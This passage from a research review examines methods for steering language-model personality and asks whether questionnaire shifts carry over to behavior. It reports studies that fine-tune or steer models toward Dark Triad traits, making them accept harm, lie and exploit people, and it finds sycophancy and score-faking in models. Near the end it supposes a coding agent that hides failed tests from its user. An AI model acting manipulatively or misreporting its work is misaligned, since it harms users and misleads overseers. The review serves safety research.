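Sun and colleagues also compared the vectors with the neuron method. Agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 with the vectors and from 3.0 to 4.2 with neurons. On the ten-point measure that Deng and colleagues used, the neuron result would be 4.2 + (6 − 3.0) = 7.2, far below the 9.64 they reported for agreeableness in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The two studies used different model versions, questions and judges. Deng's team also tested on situational questions like those it had used to find the neurons, so the neurons may work less well on other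 kinds of question.

Next, Sun and colleagues set all five traits at once, in each of the 32 combinations of high and low. The table gives the correlation, averaged over the traits, between the intended trait levels and two measures.

| Method | Interview scores | Word use in self-descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with trait adjectives | .83 | .29 |
| Personality vectors, half of each dropped at random | .65 | .30 |
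| Personality vectors, simply added | .58 | .18 |
| Changing neurons | .43 | .21 |

Dropping half of each vector's entries and doubling the rest reduces interference between the five updates. Even so, a simple prompt controlled the interview scores best. The neuron method beat every alternative on openness (.73) but had no useful effect on neuroticism (−.07). The model also followed instructions less well when the coefficients added up to more than 2, so the five traits can't all be set to full strength at once.

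### Comparing the methods

| Method | What changes | Data for finding it | Reported costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons (Deng and colleagues) | About 20,000 neuron values per trait | 36,000 questions per trait | Up to 7 points on CommonsenseQA |
| Attention heads (Zhu and colleagues) | Outputs of selected heads | One person's questionnaire | Little change in reasoning |
| One feature (Zhang and colleagues) | One added vector | 500 sentence pairs per trait and an autoencoder | Few invalid answers |
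| Many features (Courtis and Hu) | 13 added vectors for extraversion, 39 for conscientiousness | 12,000 status updates and an autoencoder | Incoherent text at high strengths |
| Subnetworks (Ye and colleagues) | 60% of weights removed in the main test | About 20 to 100 examples for role-playing | Small losses on two tests |
| Personality vectors (Sun and colleagues) | A full weight update | 10,000 dialogues for each end of a trait | Worse instruction-following when traits add up |

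The drawbacks in the last column were measured with different tests on different models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The methods' data requirements also differ less than they appear to. An autoencoder has to be trained on a large amount of text before it can be used to find a trait, but other researchers can then reuse the trained autoencoder. The neuron method may work with far fewer than 36,000 questions.

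Changing fewer components doesn't necessarily make an intervention more precise. Steering a single feature still adds a vector that feeds into every later layer, which can affect several traits at once. To measure precision, researchers need to score the other four traits each time they steer one, as Bhandari and colleagues did for directions. The main single-trait results for neurons, features and personality vectors cover only the intended trait, and Courtis and Hu list spillover onto other traits as a question for later work. Personality vectors could easily cause spillover, because the dialogues come from the same dataset in which *Activation-Space Personality Steering* found overlapping trait directions.

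All of these interventions can be undone if the original weights are available, but some make it easier to switch between personalities. A feature vector for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers, so a server could apply a different one for each user. A mask needs one bit for every weight it covers, or almost a gigabyte for seven billion weights. A merged model is simpler to run because it needs no intervention during text generation, but serving several personalities at once requires several sets of weights.

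The direct comparisons give little reason to prefer any of these methods to a good prompt if the only goal is to change a trait. In Zhang and colleagues' TRAIT results, the average distance between the high and low ends was .172 with single features and .171 with Personality Prompting. The features moved neuroticism more than the prompts did (.34 versus .09) but moved openness less (.03 versus .21).

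It is unclear whether acting on neurons works better than using well-chosen directions. Acting on neurons only tied with Personality Prompting in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, whereas the best vectors in Blas and colleagues' study slightly outscored it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the two studies used different questions and judges, and the vectors benefited from a wide search for the best settings.

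## Whether questionnaire shifts carry over to behavior

Steering may make a model agree more strongly with the questionnaire item "I am the life of the party" without changing how it writes or makes decisions. Most steering experiments measure success with a questionnaire or a judge's ratings of short texts, so they can't rule this out. Psychologists had the same doubt about people's self-descriptions and addressed it by comparing test scores with behavior outside the test. Researchers have begun to make that comparison for language models, using both personality prompts and steering.

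### The case for questionnaires

Serapio-García and colleagues make the strongest case that a model's questionnaire scores can be meaningful. They gave each of 18 models two Big Five questionnaires under 1,250 combinations of instructions and short biographies. If both questionnaires measure extraversion, the prompts that raise the score on one should also raise it on the other. The average correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait was .90 in GPT-4o, .28 in Mistral 7B Instruct and about zero in the base versions of Llama 2.

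A valid extraversion score should also correlate more strongly with the other questionnaire's extraversion score than with its agreeableness score. The researchers required correlations between matching traits to exceed those between non-matching traits by an average of at least .40. Only five of the 18 models, including GPT-4o, met this threshold. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a gap of .28, although its matching traits correlated at .84. In such a model, a high score may partly reflect a general tendency to give favorable answers.

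Four large models also wrote social media posts under 2,250 prompts that each set a trait to one of nine levels, and a separate tool estimated the personality expressed in the posts. These estimates correlated with the models' questionnaire scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 in people. But each prompt told the model how extraverted or anxious to be, and the model followed it in both tasks. The two measures would therefore agree even if questionnaire scores didn't predict how the model behaves without that instruction.

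### Risk, bias, honesty and conformity

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that small changes in context or random seed can substantially shift a model's questionnaire scores. Its experiment tested whether the scores predict behavior. Twelve instruct models, from Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, the ability to control oneself in pursuit of a goal. The models also did four tasks adapted from psychology.

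| Behavior | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones cost them | Willingness to take risks |
| Social bias | Match names from two social groups with good and bad words | Strength of the preference |
| Honesty | Answer factual questions, state a confidence level, then review it | Gap between confidence and accuracy, and between the two confidence levels |
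| Sycophancy | Answer a moral dilemma, then answer again after a user disagrees | Whether the answer changes to match the user's |

Honesty has two measures, so there were five outcomes. For each outcome, Han and colleagues noted whether each trait should raise or lower it, based on research on humans. For example, extraverted people take more risks, and people with good self-regulation stereotype less. The researchers then used regressions to check whether the models' traits were related to the outcomes in the same direction. Random guessing would give 50% agreement.

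About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in humans. Agreement ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness, and no trait did reliably better than chance. Openness was associated with stereotyping, sycophancy and consistent confidence in the expected direction, but these associations were rarely significant. Agreement was 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B. Only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance, and one such result among twelve models could be luck.

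This is weaker evidence against questionnaires than it looks, because each regression compared repeated runs of a single model, whereas human studies compare different people. The runs differed only in which of three ordinary system prompts they used, which of three levels of randomness, and which of three repetitions they were. If one person took the same test 27 times, the small differences between the scores would be mostly noise, and we wouldn't expect them to predict how many cards that person turns over.

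A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the traits a lot. The researchers prompted the models to be agreeable and measured sycophancy, then prompted them to be self-regulated and measured risk-taking. They tested how well the scores predicted whether the model had received the personality prompt. With one style of prompt, the coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, so a rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds that the prompt was present by e^3.95, or about 52. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, so a rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by only 1.03.

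Across three styles of prompt, the coefficient for sycophancy was never above 0.32, and risk-taking never reliably predicted whether a model had been given the self-regulation prompt. This is good evidence that a prompt can greatly change how a model describes itself while barely affecting a related behavior. But the researchers chose these two tasks because they had given the most counterintuitive results in the first experiment, so other behaviors might respond more. They also tested only prompts, and changing the activations could have different effects.

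### Three measurements of the same intervention

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts, fine-tuning and steering vectors in four models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Its benchmark, PsySET, measures each personality change in three ways. The model answers a multiple-choice questionnaire, GPT-4o rates the model's free answers to the situations in TRAIT, and a classifier trained on human-written essays estimates the traits from the model's writing style.

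The methods ranked differently on the three measures of extraversion: the questionnaire, answers to situations, and writing style. Fine-tuned models did well on the questionnaire but poorly on the other two. A prompt with examples produced the largest difference in style, but nearly all its high-extraversion answers to the situations received the top rating, so the model was uniformly extreme. Steering a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on situations and style. Steering every layer made the questionnaire results worse.

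The team's experiments with emotions show that a questionnaire can also miss a change. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding one vector at all layers made 72.7% of open-ended texts express the intended emotion, and the text remained fluent. But when asked to pick its current emotion from a list, the model chose the intended one only 1.7% of the time. A vector from another dataset, added at just two middle layers, had about the same effect on the texts (74.5%), but with it the model chose the intended emotion from the list 98.6% of the time.

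Banayeeanzade and colleagues also looked for side effects on a general test of trustworthiness. Steering toward agreeableness made the model agree with more stereotypes, and fine-tuning for neuroticism made it easier to talk into breaking its rules. Prompting for openness made it more careful about privacy. Each effect appeared with a particular method, so we can't tell whether the trait or the method caused it.

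### Altruism with money at stake

Economic games measure decisions about money, which are harder to confuse with changes in tone. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had Qwen 2.5-7B respond to 50 moral dilemmas under altruistic and self-interested prompts. They took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of prompts at layer 20 as an altruism direction, and used it to steer the model in these games. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say.

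The model gave $15 on average without steering and $55 with a steering coefficient of 3. Its offers also rose in the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject the split and leave both with nothing. That result is less informative, because a selfish player might also make a generous offer to avoid rejection. The model's reasons also changed. The word "kind" appeared an average of 0.02 times per response without steering and 1.1 times with a coefficient of 3.

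Steering away from altruism did not reliably make the model selfish. Its choices became slightly more self-interested down to a coefficient of −2, but stronger negative steering raised its offers in both games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction. A simpler possible explanation is that strong steering garbled the model's reasoning. Picking amounts at random between $0 and $100 would give $50 on average, so garbled reasoning would tend to raise gifts that start at $15. The researchers also found that strong steering in either direction led to choices that contradicted the model's stated reasons, and sometimes to switches between English and Chinese.

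Random choices could also account for part of the rise under positive steering, but not for an average above $50 or the kinder reasons. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the rise comes from disturbing the activations in any direction.

The researchers repeated the procedure for forgiveness and found that the model's words and choices diverged. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the model as more forgiving in every game as positive steering increased, but in three types of game its choices became less forgiving. In one, the model decides how much money to send to a partner who has betrayed it before, and the partner receives triple that amount. The steered model wrote warmly about rebuilding confidence but cautiously sent about $30.

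Choices can also be ambiguous, since a model might send more to a partner because it is generous or because it expects more back. Sun and Zhang extracted a separate direction for expecting altruism from others, and it changed the model's predictions about the other player more than the altruism direction did. Measuring both those predictions and how much the model sends would help separate the two explanations.

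### Social skills and the personality triad

The psychologist David Funder argued that persons, situations and behaviors can only be understood together. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, apply this idea to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The "person" is a sparse autoencoder feature, the situations come from TRAIT, and the behavior is performance on SocialEval, a test of social skills. The features and TRAIT scores are the same as in their *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

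The researchers reworded the 500 sentence pairs for each trait to check that the features respond to more than particular words. Some features depended on wording more than others. Before rewording, the conscientiousness feature was active in 316 more high-trait sentences than low-trait ones, and afterward the difference was 329. For neuroticism the difference fell from 274 to 151, and for openness it fell from 132 to 95, not far above the researchers' minimum of 80.

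As in the earlier paper, they say the changes in social skills match human research. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the skills.

| Steered trait | Skill | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Anger management | 29 | 52 | 52 |
| Conscientiousness | Teamwork | 43 | 61 | 63 |
| Conscientiousness | Ethical competence | 44 | 46 | 62 |
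| Extraversion | Expressive skill | 41 | 45 | 52 |
| Extraversion | Teamwork | 60 | 61 | 57 |
| Neuroticism | Confidence regulation | 57 | 52 | 41 |
| Neuroticism | Social warmth | 47 | 50 | 56 |

Some results fit human studies well, such as the loss of confidence with neuroticism. For anger management and teamwork, though, the difference between upward and downward steering comes almost entirely from downward steering, which may just have damaged the model's answers. Extraversion also lowers teamwork while neuroticism raises social warmth, which is odd. With dozens of skills and five traits, a researcher can find a human study to match many of the changes afterwards. Predicting the direction of each change in advance, as Han and colleagues did, would be a stricter test.

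The published numbers also probably contain an error. The results for energy regulation, impulse regulation, conversation and persuasion are identical to four decimals for extraversion and neuroticism, under both upward and downward steering, which is unlikely to happen by chance with two different features. Moreover, SocialEval measures whether the model can give the right answer. An extraverted person may know how to handle details and still not bother, so a skills test can miss a change in what a model tends to do.

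### Answers that make a good impression

People who take a personality test for a job often describe themselves as better than they are. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured it in nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played 50 invented people with known Big Five scores. It answered once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to make the best possible impression. The effect on a trait is

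d = average shift in score / standard deviation of the shifts

with the sign set so that a positive value means a more desirable score. If the scores rise by 0.9 on average and the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.6, d is 1.5. On ordinary rating scales, all five traits moved in the desirable direction in all nine models, and all 45 effects were significant.

Okada and colleagues then built a forced-choice version, in which the model uses a seven-point scale to indicate which of two statements about different traits describes it better. One pair might be "I finish what I start" and "I make people feel welcome". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated how desirable each statement is from 1 to 9, and an algorithm selected 30 pairs whose ratings differed by at most 0.18, so that neither statement in a pair was obviously more flattering.

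Scoring takes some care. If each choice simply gave a point to one trait, the points would always add up to 30, and no respondent could score high on everything. The researchers instead assumed that the answer depends on

(u_right − u_left) / √2

where u measures how well a statement fits the respondent and equals the trait score times a weight for that statement. They estimated the trait scores that best explain all 30 answers together.

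Only four of the 45 effects remained significant in the forced-choice format. Its scores matched the invented people's real scores somewhat less closely, although most correlations stayed at or above .50. This may be partly because the forced-choice version collected only 30 answers, compared with 60 for the rating version. Noise in the scores also lowers d, so it may account for a little of the format's apparent resistance to faking.

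Forced-choice questionnaires that pair equally desirable statements could be useful for testing steering because many trait directions seem to include a general difference between good and bad characters. If a vector makes both statements in a pair fit better by the same amount, the answer doesn't change. A shift in the answers would therefore be better evidence for a specific trait. Frising and Balcells used forced choices when they steered Llama 3.3 70B, but they didn't match the statements for desirability. Even a well-matched questionnaire measures only how a model describes itself.

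### Judges that reward the stereotype

Replacing the questionnaire with an LLM judge creates a different problem when the judge also helped select the data used to extract the direction. In Sun and Zhang's study, GPT-4.1-mini rated the responses used to extract the altruism direction, and the researchers kept only pairs that it rated as clearly different. The direction therefore points toward text that GPT-4.1-mini rates as altruistic. When the same model rates the steered text, a high score shows that the vector reproduced those qualities, but doesn't necessarily show that it led to more generous decisions. In a game about compensating someone for a loss, raising the coefficient from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism ratings but increased the payments by only 50%.

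Using a judge from another company reduces the effect of one model's quirks, but both judges have probably learned similar stereotypes from human text. Human raters have these stereotypes too, and might well be persuaded by a warm speech about second chances. It would help to show the judge only the decision, without the model's explanation, or to use no judge at all when the decision is a number.

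### Designing a better test

To show that an altruism vector makes a model more altruistic, a researcher should choose the layer and coefficient on one set of tasks and test them on another set that looks nothing like the extraction texts. Sun and Zhang's dilemmas included charitable giving, which is fairly similar to the Dictator Game. In a less similar task, the model could work alongside another agent that needs help.

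The choice should also require the model to give something up within the task. The dollars in the Dictator Game are imaginary, so the model loses nothing by being generous. If the model has a limited number of steps to finish its own job, each step it uses to help reduces its chance of success, and the researcher can count those steps.

Next, she should repeat the test with random vectors of the same length. If the altruism vector were no different from a random one, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of having a larger effect than 19 random vectors. But random vectors often do very little, so even a vector unrelated to altruism could pass this test. Vectors for unrelated traits, such as humor, are a stricter comparison because they also push the model toward a recognizable way of writing. All the vectors should leave the text about equally coherent, because otherwise the one that damages it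 most could appear to have the strongest effect.

Human data would show whether the size of the change is realistic. Most people give away half or less in the Dictator Game, so an average gift of $55 may exaggerate what an altruistic person would give. The most useful benchmark would come from people who take both the questionnaire and the behavioral test. Suppose people who score one standard deviation higher on altruism give $8 more. A vector that raises the model's questionnaire score by the same amount should then raise its gifts by about $8. If the gifts don't change, the vector has altered only the self-description. If they rise by $40, the trait is tied to behavior much more strongly in the model than in people.

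## Dark Triad traits and harmful behavior

The Dark Triad traits are more directly relevant to safety than most of the Big Five, because a manipulative or callous model could hurt the people who use it. The three traits are Machiavellianism (manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). They overlap, and psychologists have proposed that they share a "dark core", a tendency to pursue one's own advantage while ignoring, accepting or provoking harm to others. People with this tendency score low on agreeableness and on honesty-humility, the sixth HEXACO trait.

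Researchers first gave language models the Short Dark Triad questionnaire. *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that all five models in the study scored above the human average. More recent studies change the model and measure its behavior on other tests.

### Understanding feelings and sharing them

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy (recognizing what someone feels) from affective empathy (sharing the feeling). People with dark traits mostly lack affective empathy. A salesman who notices that a customer is anxious, and isn't troubled by it, can use the anxiety to close the sale. Some people also enjoy seeing others suffer, which psychologists call affective dissonance.

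Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, studied these traits in 318 people before turning to language models. The participants filled in questionnaires on dark traits and empathy, judged moral dilemmas, gambled, and played a game that rewarded lying. For the 277 people with complete data, the researchers predicted each trait from the other measures, using a regression that drops predictors that add little. The regression explained 54% of the variance in psychopathy and 26% in Machiavellianism among people it had not been fitted to. Low concern for others and pleasure in their suffering predicted both traits.

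For narcissism, the figure was −9%, so the regression did worse than guessing the average for everyone. Its predictors of narcissism, which include lying and cognitive empathy, are therefore unreliable. In Lulla and colleagues' network of correlations, a lack of concern for others was more central than affective dissonance (1.21 against 1.00), although they name dissonance as the central link between the three traits.

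### Training on questionnaire answers

Lulla and colleagues next fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to answer Dark Triad questionnaires as a very high scorer would. Safety researchers call such deliberately flawed models "model organisms", after the animals bred to study disease. The training sets had only 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism, up to 64 for psychopathy, and about 140 for all three combined. Half the answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so a model couldn't succeed just by agreeing.

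As a control, the researchers trained "light" models on the same statements with the opposite answers. They then tested every model with moral dilemmas, a lying game and the Short Dark Triad, which shares no items with the training sets. In one kind of dilemma, the harm brings too little benefit to justify it (testing cosmetics on animals, for example), and in the other it brings a large benefit, such as a cure for AIDS. The table gives averages over the seven models.

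| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Accepts harm, small benefit | Accepts harm, large benefit | Lies out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 | 22% | 50% | 1.03 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 | 54% | 71% | 1.43 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 | 40% | 68% | 1.62 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 | 50% | 71% | 1.53 |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 | 44% | 72% | 1.44 |

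The light models' scores moved the other way, to an average of 1.89 on the Short Dark Triad. This suggests that the content of the answers mattered, since fine-tuning on questionnaires alone didn't increase a model's dark traits.

The choice of dark trait to train on made surprisingly little difference. Training on Machiavellianism raised psychopathy scores more than training on psychopathy did, and every dark model scored highest on Machiavellianism. The psychopathy set was weaker in the GPT models because the researchers had to remove 20 statements that violated OpenAI's usage policies. Even so, the models seem to have learned a generally bad character more than three separate traits. That character could reflect the dark core or a stock villain.

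The increase in lying is less convincing than the other changes. A model that picked messages at random would tell 1.5 lies out of 3 on average, and all the dark models were close to that. The narcissistic models also told the truth less often when it would help the other player, in 1.81 of 3 cases instead of 2.41, which is also closer to chance. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned models followed instructions less well, so some of them may have been only partly playing the game. But random answers can't explain why the dark models accepted harm for a large benefit about 70% of the time.

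The new tasks were also closer to the training data than the study suggests. The models learned to agree with "I would cheat if there was a low chance of getting caught" and to reject "There is no excuse for lying to someone else", although no training example contained an instruction to deceive anyone. The researchers also used a system prompt to tell the model that it was a simulator of personality profiles and should emulate the matching behavior. A model could have treated the dilemmas and the game as part of the same role.

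The researchers infer "latent persona structures" inside the models from their outputs alone. Six of the seven models are closed, and they didn't examine the activations of the seventh, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

### Steering three features

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) had the same Llama model comment on 140 statements from Dark Triad questionnaires, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one. They looked for the sparse autoencoder features whose activity differed most between the two sets of comments, then steered with the top three, labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". When they repeated the search with 15 scenarios of their own, the manipulation feature came first again, but only two of the top five features recurred.

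For comparison, they chose three other features by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic". They also tried a prompt that described the model as deeply Machiavellian. The tests were the Short Dark Triad, a 36-item empathy questionnaire, 12 everyday scenarios that the researchers wrote, 20 moral dilemmas and a lying game. The questionnaire and scenario scores run from 1 to 5, with higher scores for darker answers.

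| Condition | Short Dark Triad | Scenarios | Accepts harm, small benefit | Accepts harm, large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
| Contrast features added | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |
| Contrast features subtracted | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% | 36% |
| Label features added | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% | 50% |

In Berg and Lulla's study, steering changed the model's responses to the scenarios by 0.77 points on a five-point scale, and the steered model still preferred the decent option on average. They report this change as an effect size of d = 10.62, while 0.8 counts as large in psychology. The figure is so high because d divides the change by a standard deviation, which here was the variation between five runs of one model, about 0.07 points. Human studies use the variation between people.

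The researchers conclude that features found by contrast change behavior, while features found by label change only the model's self-reports. The scenario results support this, but on the dilemmas the label features increased acceptance of harm about as much as the contrast features did. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers chose the number of features and the steering strength that had large effects on the questionnaire and the scenarios, then applied the same settings to the label features.

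Subtracting the contrast features also made the model accept more harm. If adding and subtracting the same features have the same effect, the model's answers to the dilemmas may change partly because any disturbance to the activations changes them. Steering with random features would have shown how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone.

On the empathy questionnaire, callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73 and enjoyment of others' suffering from 1.25 to 2.33, while cognitive empathy fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. People with dark traits show a similar gap between caring about others' feelings and understanding them. But the cognitive empathy score is only the model's rating of its own ability to read emotions. Under the Machiavellian prompt, this self-rating even rose to 4.27, as we might expect from a character who boasts of cunning. An emotion-recognition test would show whether steering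 leaves the ability itself intact.

### Does exploitation come apart from deception?

The study claims that steering made the model more exploitative without making it more deceptive. Four of the 12 scenarios account for about three quarters of the overall rise in scores. With steering, the model became more willing to report a colleague's error for its own advantage (its score rose from 2 to 4), claim credit for a team's work (2 to 4), let a useful misunderstanding stand (2 to 3.6) and retaliate for a public insult (2 to 3.4). Its scores stayed at 1 in the two deception scenarios, which involved letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer.

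The lying game can't confirm this, because it couldn't detect lying. The model apparently recommended option B whatever the payoffs were. Its choices were identical in every condition, even under the Machiavellian prompt, which pushed almost everything else to the top of the scale. When Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model still sent the same message.

The two deception scenarios are better evidence. Under the Machiavellian prompt, the 12 scenarios averaged 4.83, or 58 of 60 possible points, so the two deception scenarios must have averaged at least 4 even if the other ten all scored 5. These two scenarios can therefore detect deception in this model, and the three features really did leave deception in them unchanged.

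Two scenarios are still little evidence for separate mechanisms, and the line between exploitation and deception is blurry. The study counts letting a misunderstanding stand as exploitation and hiding a car's defect as deception, although both mislead someone by silence. Claiming credit for a team's work is also a kind of lie. One of the dilemmas in which steering moved the model from rejecting harm to accepting it was about hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner.

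Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may have protected honesty more strongly than kindness. The choice of features is a simpler explanation. None of the three is labeled as related to lying, and other features might raise deception as easily as these raise exploitation. Finding a feature that increases lying without increasing exploitation would greatly strengthen the case for separate mechanisms.

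Tests of the three features one at a time suggest that they have partly different effects. The "acting without consequences" feature had the broadest effect on the dilemmas, while the "disregard for societal expectations" feature did not make any new harm acceptable to the model and only strengthened choices it already endorsed. The researchers also report that the features amplify each other, because their joint effect on the scenarios exceeds the sum of the separate ones. Their figures contradict this, since the separate effects (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32) add up to 0.85 and the joint effect is 0.77.

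### Broader traits and safety tests

Other researchers have looked for links between safety and personality as a whole. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *The Better Angels of Machine Personality*, using the Myers-Briggs types. They compared 7-billion-parameter models that others had fine-tuned to each of the 16 types, then steered three of them with difference-of-means vectors. Steering one model from a "judging" to a "perceiving" type improved its privacy score by about 43% and its fairness score by about 10%. In all three cases, privacy and fairness improved but toxicity got worse.

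Many of the links Zhang and colleagues found between personality type and safety depended on the language. Models with more of the "feeling" trait did better on privacy and fairness in English but worse in Chinese. They were also easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving harmful answers. The researchers suggest that agreeable models are more accommodating. If so, a trait that makes a model kinder could also make it easier to misuse.

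In *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted three larger models to be high or low on each HEXACO trait. For one test, they had the models continue sentences chosen to provoke offensive text. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that the continuation was toxic, as estimated by a classifier.

| Prompted trait | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
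|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 21.2 | 26.1 |
| High agreeableness | 6.4 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| Low agreeableness | 33.0 | 31.8 | 36.7 |
| High honesty-humility | 8.3 | 12.1 | 15.5 |
| Low honesty-humility | 11.9 | 11.5 | 18.1 |

Low agreeableness also produced the most stereotyped answers in all three models on a separate test of social bias. In Llama, 11 of the 12 personality prompts, including the one for low conscientiousness, lowered toxicity compared with no prompt, so much of the reduction may come from giving the model a character to play.

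Low honesty-humility is part of the proposed dark core, yet it reduced toxicity in every model because the models turned to flattery. When asked to complete a sentence about people who call it out, GPT-4o-mini said they were geniuses and promised them compliments. A toxicity classifier gives such text a low toxicity score, and Wang and colleagues warn against using the trait to reduce toxicity. A manipulative model evaluated only with this kind of test might seem unusually safe.

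*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero et al., 2025) tested Big Five prompts on five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Prompting for low conscientiousness worsened results on tests of truthfulness, ethics and sycophancy, and also lowered MMLU scores. The prompt told the model to be extremely careless, lazy and irresponsible, so more wrong answers are unsurprising. Most of these tests count correct multiple-choice answers, and a model playing a careless person can fail an ethics question without being any more willing to do harm. Fitz and colleagues point out that in some models the safety scores changed while MMLU scores hardly did. That rules out a general loss of ability in those models, but the prompt could still have had more effect on questions that seem relevant to the character.

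### Training models to reject bad traits

If bad traits lead to harmful conduct, training a model to reject them should make it safer. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, tested this with 66 statements that express low conscientiousness, low agreeableness or low emotional stability, such as "I insult people". The model had to disagree with each of them while an algorithm disturbed its activations to make it agree. Training looks for the weights that minimize

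max L(f(x) + δ), over all disturbances δ no longer than ε

Here f(x) is the activations for statement x, and L is a loss that is small when the model disagrees with x. The model must therefore keep disagreeing under the worst disturbance the algorithm can find.

After a few minutes of training, Qwen3-8B complied with almost no harmful requests, whether direct or rewritten by five jailbreak methods, although the training data contained no such requests. Its scores on knowledge and math tests barely changed. It refused 66% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 53%, so a small part of the gain may come from refusing more requests in general. The method also worked on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

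The control conditions make it doubtful that the traits themselves are responsible for the drop in harmful compliance. Merzouk and colleagues also trained models on inverted answers, which agreed with the bad statements and rejected the good ones, on shuffled answers, and on statements about art, intellect and sociability. Harmful compliance could fall to a low level in all of these conditions, but the models lost much more of their general ability. If the trait were the cause, a model trained to endorse insulting people should become more willing to help with harm. Its compliance may have fallen because the model was too damaged to give a usable harmful answer.

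The traits may still matter for reducing harmful compliance without damaging the model's general ability. When the researchers compared models at the same low level of harmful compliance, the one trained only to reject bad statements kept at least 19% more of its score on a short version of MMLU than any alternative. But this model also practiced a single reply, disagreement, which may resemble refusal inside the model. The researchers propose comparing the direction for disagreement with the direction for refusing harmful requests, which would help determine whether the traits or the practice in disagreeing explains the result.

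### A disposition, or a villain's lines

An intervention that raises both Dark Triad scores and harmful choices might strengthen a disposition that causes the harm, or it might make the model write as a villain, who would give dark answers to questionnaires and dilemmas alike. The harm is equally real in either case if the model can act, for example by deleting someone's files. The difference matters for prediction because, if questionnaires and harm tests only sample the same kind of text, a low Dark Triad score is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it is doing ordinary work and not playing a villain.

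Much of the evidence fits the interpretation that the models are playing a villain. Training on one dark trait raised all three, and the features that Berg and Lulla used came from a contrast between two characters. Nearly all of the harm tests are hypothetical choices in which the unethical option is easy to recognize. The "evil" persona vector from Anthropic's fellows program likewise made models talk about unethical acts, which is different from committing them.

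However, a stock villain would also hide a car's defect, and the steered Llama model didn't. The flattery under low honesty-humility isn't typical of a stock villain either. Models seem to distinguish between several kinds of bad character, so a single good–bad direction can't be the whole explanation. These characters could still be more specific roles.

Subtracting the features should help separate the readings, because a disposition that causes harm should cause less of it when weakened. In the steered Llama model, subtraction increased acceptance of harm in the dilemmas and left the scenario scores almost unchanged, but those scores were already so low that they could hardly fall. A more informative test would start with a model that already does harm during ordinary work, such as a coding agent that hides failed tests from its user. Researchers could check whether the dark features become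 active just before the agent hides a failure, and whether subtracting them makes it report the failures.

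## Schwartz's basic values

A personality trait describes what someone tends to do, while a value is a goal that someone considers important. A person can value achievement and still put off work. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the best-known theory of values, which treats them as goals that guide people across many situations (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025, *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*).

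Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire describes imaginary people in statements such as "It is important to him/her to have a good time." Respondents rate on a six-point scale how similar they are to each person. The revised version has 57 statements and measures 19 values, which subdivide an earlier list of ten.

### The circle of values

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighboring values are compatible because the same action can serve both, and values on opposite sides conflict. The table lists the ten values in order around the circle, so universalism, in the last row, is next to self-direction, in the first, on the circle.

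| Value | Goal | Opposite, if evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Security |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Tradition |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Conformity |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Benevolence |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Universalism |
| Security | Safety and stability | Self-direction |
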